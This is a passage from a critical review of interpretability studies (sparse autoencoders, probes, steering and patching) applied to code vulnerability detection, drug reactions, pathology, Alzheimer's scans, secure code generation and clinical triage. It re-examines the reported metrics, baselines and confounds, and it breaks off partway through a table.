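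Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *SAGE*. They credit Melo and colleagues with pioneering the use of SAEs for bug detection, and cite evidence that random splits of older vulnerability datasets can leak information. They argue that models' activations contain a signal of vulnerability, but that information about what the code does swamps it. In deep layers, the signal makes up less than 5% of the activation's magnitude. They train an SAE together with the classifier, using the labels, so that its features separate vulnerable code from safe code, and report that this raises the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 12.7 times. Because the training rewards features that separate the two classes, this increase is less remarkable than it would otherwise be.

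Shan and colleagues measure detection with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The measure is sensible because a detector that flags everything also scores 0. Their headline result is a 318% gain on unfamiliar data, but how good that is depends on the starting score. It could be a rise from 0.05 to 0.21 or from 0.20 to 0.84, and only the second would make a good detector.

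### Adverse drug reactions

Berkowitz and colleagues started from a published reference set of 399 drug–injury pairs covering acute kidney injury, acute liver injury, heart attacks and bleeding in the upper digestive tract. Trials, observational studies and case reports support a causal link for 165 of the pairs. The other 234 have no such evidence.

The researchers gave Gemma 2 9B only the drug's name. When a name had several tokens, they kept each feature's highest value, which left 131,072 numbers per drug. They trained a logistic regression for each injury, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, and tested it using five-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times. SAE features from layer 9 gave AUROCs of 0.957 for kidney injury, 0.902 for liver injury, 0.954 for heart attacks and 0.963 for bleeding.

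Each classifier was trained on about 100 drugs on average, with more than a thousand times as many features as drugs, so overfitting is a concern. Berkowitz and colleagues checked for it by shuffling the labels and repeating the analysis. Shuffled labels rarely gave scores as high as the real ones (p = 0.020 for kidney injury and below 0.001 for the rest), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the results.

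Berkowitz and colleagues also compared the classifiers with two alternatives. The first was to ask Gemma whether a drug causes an injury and use the probability it gave to "Yes" or "No". This worked significantly worse for every injury except liver injury. However, the classifiers had an advantage because they learned from labelled drugs while the prompt had no examples, and Berkowitz and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to improve the prompt. The second and more important baseline was a small neural network trained on the raw activations, which did about as well as the SAE classifiers. They see this as good news because it suggests that the SAE loses little of the information, but it also means that the SAE did not improve prediction, much as Kantamneni and colleagues would have expected.

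The high scores are good evidence that the activations for a drug's name contain information about its known harms, presumably because the model read about them during training. The scores are not evidence that the method can find new harms, although Berkowitz and colleagues raise that possibility. A better test would use reactions that doctors discovered only after the model's training data ended.

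If the aim were to learn what the model encodes about individual drugs, I would first check for confounding by drug class. Ibuprofen and ketoprofen belong to the same class, have similar names and can both cause stomach bleeding. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a classifier can succeed by recognising the class. Shuffling the labels can't expose this, because it also breaks the link between class and injury. Performance improved considerably between layer 0 and layer 9, so similar spelling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the model may still be encoding drug classes rather than facts about each drug. A simple remedy is to keep all the drugs in a class on the same side of the train-test split, but the paper does not mention doing so.

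The features are not interpretable enough to support the paper's argument. In a brief manual check, only 46.6% were even "somewhat science related". Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that the footwear feature in the kidney classifier reflects conditions that affect mobility or circulation. That could be true, but reasoning this loose could connect almost any label to the kidneys. A pharmacologist would learn little from a list of weights if half the labels are irrelevant.

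### Prostate cancer relapse across scanners and stains

A pathology model's activations reflect how a laboratory cut, stained and scanned the tissue, as well as the disease. *EXPOSE* tests whether removing the features that identify the scanner makes predictions more reliable. The model predicts whether a man's prostate cancer will return within five years of surgery, and all the data come from one hospital in Hamburg.

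The Hamburg team had images of 8,141 tissue spots, each scanned on both an Aperio and a 3DHistech scanner. This is a good design because a classifier that tells apart two images of the same tissue must be using the scanner and not the biology. The team trained an SAE with 3,840 features and ranked the features by how strongly each indicated the 3DHistech scanner. They set the highest-ranked features to zero and trained a relapse classifier on the Aperio images. They then tested it on both scanners and on four unseen variants: tissue from another part of the prostate, thinner slices, thicker slices and much longer staining. No patient's images appeared in both the training and test sets.

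| Input to the relapse classifier | AUROC, both scanners | AUROC, four unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 SAE features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| SAE features, 256 removed | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| SAE features, 3,500 removed | 0.692 | 0.622 |

On the unseen variants, removing 3,500 features raised the AUROC by less than 0.01 compared with raw activations, but on thin slices the AUROC fell from 0.605 to 0.586. Three of the four variants have only about 290 test images each, which is far too few to measure an AUROC to within 0.01, although comparing two classifiers on the same images is somewhat more precise.

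The number 3,500 also comes from the best result on the unseen variants. Removing 256 features worked best on validation images from the two scanners, but with that setting the classifier did slightly worse on the unseen variants than one using raw activations. A hospital with a new staining process would not know in advance that 3,500 was the better choice.

Even the small gain doesn't support the team's explanation for it. The team ranked the features from those that point most strongly to the 3DHistech scanner to those that point most strongly to the Aperio scanner, so removing the top 3,500 leaves the 340 that best identify Aperio. These are hardly scanner-neutral, and all four unseen variants came from the Aperio scanner anyway. Perhaps the classifier overfitted less with 340 features than with 3,840.

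Removing 3,500 random features and predicting relapse again would test that idea. The team did remove random features as a control, but only when measuring how images cluster by relapse and by scanner. On that measure, targeted removal had a clearly larger effect than random removal for moderate numbers of features, which is reasonable evidence that some features carry scanner information. It is still unknown whether removing them helps to predict relapse, or whether any of these results would hold at a second hospital. The comparison also leaves out tumour grade and other clinical information that doctors already use to estimate the risk of relapse.

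### Alzheimer's disease and age

Brains shrink with age as well as with Alzheimer's disease, so a feature that seems to detect the disease may only detect old age. In *GeoSAE*, Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of age and disease in BrainIAC, a foundation model for brain scans. They used 13,218 scans from 1,974 people in ADNI, an American study, and 1,266 scans from 690 people in AIBL, an Australian one.

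An ordinary SAE on layer 9 of BrainIAC used only 23 of its 1,536 features. Nerrise and colleagues added a training term that encourages similar features for scans that BrainIAC represents similarly, which raised the number in use to 161. To label a feature, they computed its correlation with each clinical variable after removing the part that both share with age:

ρ = (r_fd − r_fa × r_da) / (√(1 − r_fa²) × √(1 − r_da²))

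Here r_fd is the correlation between the feature and the diagnosis, r_fa between the feature and age, and r_da between the diagnosis and age. If these are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40, the age-corrected correlation is 0.13. In the actual data, every feature correlated more strongly with age than with diagnosis, so without the age correction none would have received an Alzheimer's label. The analysis also corrected for testing many features and variables at once, as a geneticist would expect.

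They then tried to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment, a milder loss of memory or thinking, would develop Alzheimer's disease. Of 926 such people in ADNI, 343 developed the disease. They kept all scans from each person in the same part of the data.

| Predictor | Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and the APOE4 risk gene | 3 | 0.643 |
| Raw BrainIAC activation | 768 | 0.687 |
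| Image network trained from scratch | whole scan | 0.729 |
| Principal components of the activation | 16 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary SAE | 16 | 0.737 |
| β-VAE, an older method for separating features | 16 | 0.740 |
| GeoSAE, 16 most often active features | 16 | 0.746 |
| GeoSAE, 16 random features | 16 | 0.574 |

These baselines are unusually good, and they show that the SAE adds little. GeoSAE beats principal component analysis, a standard data-compression method that long predates deep learning, by 0.012. With a dictionary twice as large, GeoSAE scores 0.734 and that advantage disappears. Its lead over the raw activation looks larger, but the paper gives the raw score as 0.732 in its introduction and 0.687 in its table of results. If the higher figure is right, most of that lead disappears. The random features, however, are a weak control because they are probably active much less often than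 the 16 selected ones.

The F1 score also depends on the classifier's cut-off. At the default setting, the classifier catches 49.2% of the people who developed Alzheimer's disease and correctly clears 82.1% of the others, which gives an F1 of about 0.55. Flagging all 926 people would give 0.54. The classifier's AUROC of 0.746 is better than chance, so here too, matching the trivial rule on F1 doesn't mean that the classifier is useless.

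The age correction applies only to the labels, so a feature labelled as Alzheimer's-related after correction can still give the classifier plenty of information about age. The paper compares the 16 features with age, sex and APOE4 only as separate sets of predictors. Adding the features to a model that already includes those three would show what they contribute beyond them. Removing all the Alzheimer's features lowered the AUROC by only 0.017, so features with other labels must predict the disease nearly as well.

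The timing of the scans is a more serious problem. Nerrise and colleagues used each person's latest available scan and do not mention excluding scans from after the diagnosis. If someone was diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease in 2015 and had a last scan in 2018, the classifier would be detecting a disease that doctors had already found. This is more plausible because 26 of the 161 features were associated with taking memantine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Nerrise and colleagues suggest that the medication affects brain structure, but the features may instead identify people who are already ill. Using only scans from before the diagnosis would resolve this.

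In the Australian replication, which used the features without retraining, their average strengths were similar in both groups (r = 0.97), and their age-corrected correlations with diagnosis also agreed well (r = 0.89). The second figure is fairly good evidence that the labels carry over. But only 11 people with mild cognitive impairment in AIBL developed Alzheimer's disease, too few to test the prediction, so the 0.746 result has no external validation.

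### Which confounds the researchers looked for

| Task | Checked or controlled | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Java bugs | What the function does, differences between datasets | Shared projects, choice of layer |
| Drug reactions | Chance results from many features | Drug class |
| Prostate relapse | Differences between scanners, patients on both sides of the split | Other hospitals, effect of removing random features on prediction |
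| Alzheimer's disease | Age in feature labels, repeated scans of one person | Age in the predictor, scans from after diagnosis |

The medical imaging teams kept each patient's data on one side of the split and carefully considered scanners and age. In software engineering, the equivalent of a patient is probably a project, and Melo and colleagues do not describe keeping projects together in their Java study. The drug study has the same problem with drug classes. A medical reviewer might have noticed the missing grouping in the Java study sooner than a software engineer, because repeated measurements from one person are a familiar problem in medicine.

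Medicine insists most strongly on external validation, but neither imaging study tested its disease prediction on patients from an independent group. Melo and colleagues did test their classifiers on other datasets, but they reported the results in a way that makes them hard to judge. The three medical studies all compared SAE features with raw activations, a baseline the Java paper lacks. None of the four original studies tried its classifier on a network with random weights, so they cannot show how much of their scores depends on what the network learned in training.

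## Steering and patching experiments on code models

Steering and patching change the network's activations, unlike the classifiers in the Java, drug and imaging studies. Code models suit such experiments because running a program shows whether it works. A researcher changes an activation, has the model write a program, runs the program against its tests and counts the passes.

Tahimic and Cheng did this with SAE features. Most of the steering studies that followed in 2026 instead use directions taken from average activations, and their goal is more secure code. Security is harder to score than correctness.

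### How Tahimic and Cheng chose their features

Tahimic and Cheng ran Gemma 2 2B on MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt contained a description, three tests and a line inviting a solution. The model wrote one program per problem, without random sampling, and a program counted as correct if it passed all three tests. They used 50% of the problems to choose features, 10% to set thresholds and steering strengths, and 40% for the experiments.

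They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt and converted it into features with the Gemma Scope SAEs. They discarded features that were active on more than 2% of ordinary text, then searched all 26 layers using two scores. For prediction, they used a t-statistic, which measures how much a feature's average strength differed between problems the model solved and problems it failed, relative to the noise. For steering, they took the share of solved problems on which a feature was active and subtracted the share of failed ones. They used each score in both directions to get four features: one to predict correct programs, one to predict incorrect ones, and one to steer towards each.

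The feature chosen for steering towards correct code had a separation score of 0.221. A feature active on 50% of solved problems and 28% of failed ones would score about the same, which is far from the clean separation the method is meant to find.

Before filtering, the search covered more than 400,000 features. Even if all of them were noise, the largest t-statistic would typically be between 4 and 5. The two selected features scored 5.1 and 5.7, so Tahimic and Cheng needed to test them on separate problems, which they did.

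Both features are measured at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, so neither can respond to the code itself. This conflicts with Tahimic and Cheng's suggestion that one feature detects irregularities typical of errors and that the other wrongly marks well-formatted incorrect code as correct. The features may instead track how hard the problem looks.

### Checking the F1 of 0.821

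The feature for predicting wrong programs has a precision of 0.703, a recall of 0.985 and an F1 of 0.821. Tahimic and Cheng call this reliable and propose using the feature as an alarm for programs that developers should review.

Gemma 2 2B solved 29.9% of the problems, so 70.1% of its programs were wrong. Labelling every program wrong would therefore give an F1 of 2 × 0.701 / 1.701 = 0.824, slightly higher than the feature's.

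The published percentages fit a test set of 388 problems, from which the counts can be reconstructed.

| | Wrong programs | Right programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature predicts an error | 268 | 113 | 381 |
| Feature predicts no error | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 272 | 116 | 388 |

A developer who relied on this alarm would review 381 of the 388 programs, and more than half of the seven it did not flag would be wrong.

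The AUROC of about 0.6 is more informative. With 388 problems, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.54 to 0.66, so the feature probably contains a little information about whether the model will fail. The chosen threshold discards most of that information. This often happens when someone tunes a threshold for F1 and most cases are positive, because flagging nearly everything then gives close to the highest possible F1.

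The feature for predicting correct programs has an F1 of only 0.504, compared with 0.821 for the feature that predicts errors, but this gap mostly reflects how often the model fails. Correct programs are rarer, so labelling every program correct would score just 0.460. When each feature is compared with the trivial rule of giving every program the label it predicts, the correctness feature does better than the error feature. The gap is therefore weak evidence for Tahimic and Cheng's conclusion that the model represents errors but has no matching representation of correctness.

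The same arithmetic accounts for two of the paper's other results. In the instruction-tuned model, which solves 38.4% of the problems, the error feature's F1 is 0.772, against 0.762 for flagging every program as incorrect. The paper also reports that F1 rises to 0.986 at a much higher sampling temperature and presents this as a sign of robustness. Flagging every program would also score about 0.986 if about 97% of them failed, which could easily happen with a small model at that temperature.

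### The net effect of steering

Tahimic and Cheng steered the model towards correct code by adding the chosen feature's direction at layer 16, with a strength of 29. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones. In one repair, a function meant to count the characters in a string had returned zero for every character, and the steered version counted them correctly.

Steering fixes 4.04% of wrong programs and breaks 14.66% of correct ones, but these percentages aren't directly comparable because wrong programs are more common. For every 100 problems, steering fixes 70.1 × 0.0404 = 2.8 programs and breaks 29.9 × 0.1466 = 4.4. The net loss of about 1.6 correct programs lowers the model's pass rate from 29.9% to about 28.4%.

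Steering fixed 11 programs and broke 17. In 28 flips of a fair coin, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that steering makes the model worse overall, though it does make a useful improvement unlikely.

Tahimic and Cheng describe the 4.04% repair rate as statistically significant (p < 0.001). One of their two tests compares it with no steering. Without steering or randomness, the model writes the same program again, so the baseline repair rate is zero by definition and a single repaired program would exceed it. Only the other test, against a control feature, provides evidence about this particular direction.

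They acknowledge the trade-off and suggest steering only when the error feature predicts a failure. But that feature predicts failure for all but three of the correct programs, so at least 14 of the 17 would still break. Selective steering needs a much better predictor.

Steering towards wrong code failed more obviously. It needed a steering strength of 287, and the model filled its programs with the digit 8. The steered feature mostly promotes tokens that are versions of the word "eight". Tahimic and Cheng say their selection method did not find a useful feature for incorrect code.

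### Removing a direction, with one control

Tahimic and Cheng edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that the model could no longer write the correct-steering direction. This broke 83.6% of the previously correct programs (about 97), while removing a control feature's direction broke 19.0% (about 22). The gap is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of problems.

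The difference could still be due to luck in the choice of control, because there was only one, a layer 1 feature that did not distinguish right programs from wrong ones. The statistical test treats the 116 programs as the sample, so it can establish that these two directions differ, but not that the correct-steering direction differs from directions in general. For that question, the sample is a single control feature. If the steering feature were no different from a randomly chosen one, it would do more damage than one random control half the time, and more than all 19 of a set of 19 controls only 5% of the time.

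The control is also poorly matched. Layer 1 mostly handles individual words, whereas the steering feature comes from layer 16, where the model has combined much more of the prompt. Better controls would come from layer 16 and be about as active on coding prompts as the steering feature. Some should be active on nearly all code, whether right or wrong. If removing those features also destroyed most programs, the original result would have little to do with correctness.

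After the direction was removed, the model often wrote relevant comments or nothing at all instead of a flawed program. The tokens that the direction promotes most are spaces, tabs and comment marks. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a function, so a model that has trouble indenting can't write a working function, even if it represents the problem accurately. I think the experiment gives good evidence that the direction helps the model produce code, but almost no evidence that it represents *correct* code.

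Another control result makes the steering experiment harder to interpret. Tahimic and Cheng also removed the direction associated with wrong programs, hoping to repair some of them. This fixed 2.2% of the wrong programs, but removing the control direction fixed 5.5%, more than steering towards correct code had fixed. Removing a direction is a different intervention from adding one, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it does mean that an unrelated disturbance can repair programs at about the same rate as steering.

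### One direction for secure code

In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that would make models avoid security flaws that functional tests can miss, such as those that let an attacker into the database. They showed a model a secure and an insecure version of the same Python code, labelled A and B in varying order, and recorded the activation for each choice. Their steering direction was the average difference in activation between the secure and insecure choices, and fifty pairs were enough to find it.

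They added the direction at one layer in six models and tested the models on 91 coding prompts covering 34 types of weakness. Unit tests checked whether the code worked. Two static analysers, CodeQL and Sonar, checked its security by searching for known vulnerable patterns without running it. The code counted as insecure if either analyser flagged it.

With steering, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose in all six models, from 52.8% to 60.3% in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, from 49.7% to 52.9% in Llama 3.1 8B, and by less than one percentage point in StarCoder2. Five random directions of the same size averaged 49.0% on Llama, so a disturbance of that size does not by itself explain the gain. Using five random directions is a stronger control than using a single feature, but it covers only one of the six models. Reversing the steering direction should have made Llama's code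 worse, but the share was 50.6%, about the same as without steering. In DeepSeek and Mistral, reversal clearly lowered the share.

The benefit carried over to other languages and kinds of weakness. Wendlinger and colleagues used the same Python direction on a second benchmark, which covers five languages and checks security by running the programs. With steering, the share of Llama's programs that were both working and secure rose from 13.6% to 16.8%. Steering improved the average, but it failed on the first benchmark's code-injection task, where Llama wrote seven working programs in ten attempts and none was secure.

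When the researchers instead put a comment about security at the start of the prompt, StarCoder2's security rate rose from 61.3% to 81.7%, but the share of programs that worked fell from 73.0% to 19.6%. The model often wrote only comments, which contain no vulnerabilities, so the change would have looked like a success if only static analysers had scored it.

Constrained decoding, which forces the model to include or avoid certain code, beat steering on the first benchmark for Llama, where 59.2% of programs were both working and secure, against 52.9% with steering. Steering was slightly ahead on the second. The results for Mistral are hard to use because its steered scores in the comparison with other methods match, after rounding, those of *unsteered* CodeLlama elsewhere in the paper. This looks like a copying error that makes steering look worse than it was.

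### Separate directions for safety and correctness

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, fitted new directions for each of five vulnerabilities. They collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable programs written by Llama 3.1 8B, then asked which of the model's 1,024 attention heads mattered. Attention heads move information between tokens.

They trained a probe on each head, then switched off the 256 heads with the most accurate probes one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for safe code changed. The heads' rankings by probe accuracy and by causal effect were almost unrelated, with correlations no larger than 0.072 in absolute value. For each vulnerability, the head with the largest causal effect ranked between 64th and 249th on probe accuracy. However, testing only the top quarter of heads makes a correlation harder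 to find, so one could still exist across all 1,024.

Steering only towards safety often made the code less useful. Yan and Yao's method, DuoSteer, therefore adds a second direction, computed from safe programs that worked and safe programs that didn't, and applies each direction at the attention heads where it has the most effect. They used CodeQL to assess security and GPT-4.1 to assess whether each program did the required task. Unit tests were available for three of the vulnerabilities.

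| Vulnerability | Vulnerable programs | Correct according to GPT-4.1 | Passed unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loading of saved data | 64.7% → 0% | 58.8% → 94.1% | 62.7% → 88.2% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% | 86.3% → 78.4% |
| Code injection | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% | 43.1% → 51.0% |
| Path traversal | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% | no tests |
| Missing certificate checks | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% | no tests |

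Two vulnerabilities account for most of the improvement in security. For code injection, GPT-4.1 accepted only 25.5% of the original programs, although 43.1% passed the unit tests, so at least one of these measures is far off. In each of the three cases, however, steering moved both measures in the same direction, which is more important here.

Yan and Yao report that they chose the settings behind these figures on the same questions they used for evaluation. When they repeated the selection on separate data, the result for loading saved data did not change, and their method still beat the baseline on the combined score for four of the five vulnerabilities. This score multiplies the share of correct programs by the share of safe ones, which can differ from the share that are both. If half the programs are correct and half are safe, the score is 25%, but the share that are both could be anywhere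 from zero to half.

The best result also depends on whether the model's output is sampled randomly. Without randomness, the combined score for loading saved data rose from 20.8 to 94.1. With ordinary random sampling, it rose from 9.7 to 39.6. This is still a real improvement, but developers whose assistants use random sampling shouldn't expect a score near 94.

Prompting was competitive with steering in one case, cross-site scripting, where a list of pitfalls in the prompt cut the vulnerability rate from 54.9% to 15.7% while keeping 86.3% of programs correct. For loading saved data, the same kind of prompt reduced vulnerabilities to 11.8% but also reduced correctness to 15.7%, and steering was clearly better. The random controls are harder to assess because Yan and Yao report no benefit from random directions or random heads but give no numbers.

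They repeated the whole procedure on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the combined score rose for all five vulnerabilities, though several of the gains could be due to chance. They did not test whether a direction for one vulnerability works on another. In 71% of their training pairs for loading saved data, the safe version replaces a dangerous function with a safe one. The direction may therefore represent little more than "don't use `pickle`", a Python module that can run an attacker's code when it loads a file. That would be useful to a developer, but it is much narrower than a representation of security.

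### Does the effect carry over to other mistakes?

Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues tested this for cryptography in *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026). Cryptographic code can go wrong by using a fixed key, an outdated hash function or a predictable random number. They built 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages, covering ten kinds of mistake. The two programs in a pair differ only in the relevant choice. For example, one uses SHA-256 and the other uses the weaker SHA-1.

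Subtracting the activations within each pair gave a "repair vector". Repair vectors for the same mistake pointed in similar directions across languages, with average cosine similarities between 0.61 and 0.69, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Vectors for different mistakes within one language were much less similar, averaging 0.10 to 0.13. Lu and colleagues extracted a single direction from what the repairs shared and used it to steer each of five models on 200 new prompts, with 30 attempts per prompt.

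The share of programs that made the secure choice rose by 5.3 to 15.0 percentage points. To test transfer, they refitted the direction without examples of the mistake being tested. Most of the benefit remained, with Llama gaining 13.2 points instead of 15.0 and Qwen2.5-Coder, the weakest case, gaining 3.9 instead of 5.3. A direction that encoded only "use SHA-256" could not explain this. They had chosen the layer and steering strength using all ten mistakes, so the test was not fully independent of the held-out mistake, but it is the best evidence in these studies that steering can affect something broader than a single function call. The evidence covers only cryptographic mistakes.

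The weakness is in how Lu and colleagues scored the programs. They judged security using rules written for each kind of mistake, and validity by checking whether the program parsed or compiled and contained the required operations with suitable arguments. They ran no functional tests, so a program that encrypts a message and then fails to recover it could still count as valid. Even by this lenient standard, validity fell in four of the five models. The share of programs that were both secure and valid rose by 2.3 to 9.7 percentage points, but the smallest gain was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

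They also used Wendlinger and colleagues' method to find a direction from their own program pairs. On the combined score, it did slightly better than their own method for Llama, 58.5% against 57.2%, and worse for the other four models. DeepSeek scored slightly lower with it than without steering. The comparison used one layer and one strength for every method, which may not suit them all equally.

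None of these three security methods uses SAE features, which fits the advice to start with directions taken directly from activations when the aim is to control output. Lu and colleagues do mention a system, THEA, that looks for SAE features related to vulnerabilities.

### Patching misleading comments and names

Unlike steering, which pushes a model toward new behavior, patching can trace information already in the model's input. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) used patching to study what happens when a comment or function name contradicts the code. They wrote three versions of each of 45 short Python functions. In one original, for example, the name includes "even" and the code checks for even numbers. One variant changes "even" to "odd" in the name, and the other keeps the name but changes the code.

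Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted what each function returns, and their predictions were checked against the result of running it. Names or comments that contradicted the code lowered accuracy by 39.7 percentage points on average, and many of the wrong answers matched the misleading name or comment. The models also wrote unit tests for the functions, and the share of correct assertions fell by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points.

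These numbers don't estimate how often stale comments mislead models in practice, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept a pair only if at least one of the four models answered the original correctly and then followed the misleading cue. This rule guarantees that at least a quarter of all comparisons go from right to wrong. In the unit-test task, they score tests against the code, though they acknowledge that neither the code nor the comment is automatically right. If the comment describes what the programmer wanted and the code has a bug, a test that follows the comment will fail, as it should, but this scoring counts it as incorrect.

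They then patched activations between two versions of a function, one token and layer at a time, and scored each patch by how far it moved the model's preference between the two possible answers. A score of 0 means the preference did not change, and 1 means it matched the preference in the run that supplied the activation.

The changed word had a median score of 1.01, peaking around layer 2. The final token had a median of 1.00, peaking around layers 23 to 26. A few other tokens had a median of 0.52 around layers 10 and 11. In the even-or-odd example, one of these was the 0 in the line that tests the remainder.

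The two high scores were almost inevitable. The prompts differ at only one word, so replacing that word's activation near the start of the network practically turns one prompt into the other. Replacing the final token's activation near the end practically supplies the answer. These results confirm that the procedure works. The result for the middle tokens is the real finding, because nothing in the design required the information to pass through so few of them. In half of the runs, at most one middle token scored at least 0.3, the researchers' cut-off.

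Patching in the opposite direction gave the same pattern, as did other cut-offs. Copying activations from an unrelated function would be a useful further control, since it would show how much of the 0.52 comes from disturbing an important token. In their threats to validity, Abdelsalam and colleagues write that patching shows where an effect arises but not which attention heads or other components produce it. They did not study security, and their results concern small functions with deliberate contradictions, not whole repositories.

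### What running the code leaves open

Executable tests show whether an intervention changed the programs a model writes, and whether the change improved their performance on those tests. Readers can therefore calculate the net loss in Tahimic and Cheng's experiment from the figures they report, and the result does not depend on how convincingly a feature is labelled.

Functional tests are weaker evidence that a program is correct. MBPP has three tests per problem, and in this study the model could read all three in the prompt, so a program could pass by handling only those cases. Functional tests also rarely simulate an attack, so the security studies had to rely mostly on static analysers and written rules, which can miss a vulnerability that doesn't fit a known pattern.

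A pass or fail result is too coarse to identify a mechanism. A program can fail because the model misunderstood the problem, forgot to indent a line or wrote nothing, and the test records the same failure each time. Researchers could learn much more from the same runs by sorting the failures, since Python already distinguishes a program it can't parse from one that crashes and one that returns the wrong value. Tahimic and Cheng broke 97 programs by removing a direction. If most of those programs don't parse or are empty, the direction is probably about writing code. Their claim about correctness becomes much more plausible if most run normally and return wrong answers.

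Some claims about mechanism also imply predictions that researchers can test without examining the network's internals. Tahimic and Cheng found that steering towards correct code increased attention to the tests in the prompt by 14.6 percentage points and reduced attention to the description. They conclude that successful programs depend on attending to the tests, and they advise developers to favour test cases over detailed descriptions. But that steering broke more programs than it fixed, so the extra attention can hardly be a sign of success. To test their advice, they could remove only the descriptions from the prompts, then only the tests, and count how many programs still pass in each case.

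## Steering and probing experiments on clinical language models

Researchers cannot check medical advice by running tests, as they can with code. To correct a clinical model's mistakes, they need physicians to decide the right answer and a rule for judging whether the model gave it. They also have to explain why a model sometimes answers wrongly even when a probe can read the right answer from its activations.

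### A probe that does better than its model

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability methods could correct errors in triage, which here means deciding whether a patient's message describes a hazard that someone must act on. One physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians labelled every case independently and settled disagreements by consensus, judging 144 cases hazardous and 256 benign.

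The study follows the conventions of medical research more closely than most interpretability research. An ethics board approved it, most of the rates have confidence intervals, and an appendix includes a TRIPOD+AI checklist. The checklist marks model development as "not applicable" because the language models were already trained. But the team trained its own probes, SAE and steering directions, and a machine learning reviewer would ask about those first.

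Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general-purpose chat model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards, so its sensitivity (the medical name for recall) was 45%. A linear probe on its layer 23 activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the sensitivity from the AUROC and report a 53-point "knowledge-action gap".

The subtraction mixes two scales, because sensitivity, unlike AUROC, depends on the cut-off. A model that ranked all 400 cases perfectly but flagged only the worst ten would have an AUROC of 1 and a sensitivity of 7%. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of cases correctly and Qwen 70%, a gap of 26 points. Calling every case benign would give an accuracy of 64%.

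Some of the remaining gap comes from how the team scored Qwen's answers. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" and counted a miss if it found none. Because the prompt described the message as shared by a care coordinator, Qwen often wrote about the patient in the third person, and the program counted advice to contact the patient's provider as a miss. A refined search counted 105 detected hazards instead of 65, which raised sensitivity to 73%. By that count, about half of the 79 errors the team set out to correct were not errors. In addition, 21 of the written hazards concern privacy, where a good answer might not mention a doctor or an ambulance.

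### What the probe could have used

Hazards made up 132 of the 200 physician-written cases but only 12 of the 200 real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell the two sources apart would therefore have an AUROC of 0.83. Basu and colleagues report Qwen's answers separately for each source but don't separate the probe's results.

The overall AUROC of 0.982 does limit how much of the result the source can explain. The data contain 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of one hazardous and one benign case, so the probe ranks about 660 of them the wrong way round. Even if all 660 mistakes were among the 8,976 pairs in which both cases are written, the probe would still have an AUROC of about 0.93 on the written cases, so it must have picked up something about hazards as well as the source. A hospital would want to screen real messages, but these give only 2,256 pairs, so the AUROC on them could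 be as low as 0.71.

The probe may have needed little more than the messages' vocabulary. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at layer 0, where the network has done almost no processing. The team averaged the activations over every token in the message, which at that depth is close to counting words. The study doesn't include a word-count classifier, an obvious baseline given how well word counts did in *AxBench*. The probe also learned from hundreds of labelled cases what these physicians considered a hazard, whereas Qwen had only a short prompt. The result is good evidence that the messages contain information about the hazard and that Qwen's activations preserve it, but weaker evidence that Qwen "knows" the patient is in danger.

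A model can also rank patients well and still miss emergencies because its threshold for flagging them is too high. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) examined this using cases from an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48% of emergencies. They asked several models, including the one reportedly behind the service, for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. These probabilities gave AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 and were obtained without examining the models' activations.

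If missing an emergency is R times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a model should refer anyone whose probability of an emergency exceeds 1/(1 + R). For R = 5, that is 17%. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The threshold did not explain all of the service's failures, and a 7-billion-parameter model may be much worse at estimating probabilities. But Basu and colleagues did not ask Qwen for a probability, so their study doesn't show whether Qwen ignores the information or uses it too cautiously.

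### Corrections and disruptions

Basu and colleagues ran their first intervention on a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes part of its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can set by hand. They ran the other interventions on Qwen. In one, they trained an SAE and set 20 hazard-related features to their average level on the hazards Qwen had caught. In another, they subtracted the average activation on missed hazards from the average on caught ones and added the resulting direction to the activation at the last token.

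The paper counts this last method twice, as activation patching at layer 22 and as a "truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23. Both use the same formula at adjacent layers, so there are three distinct methods rather than four.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
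| Qwen, SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
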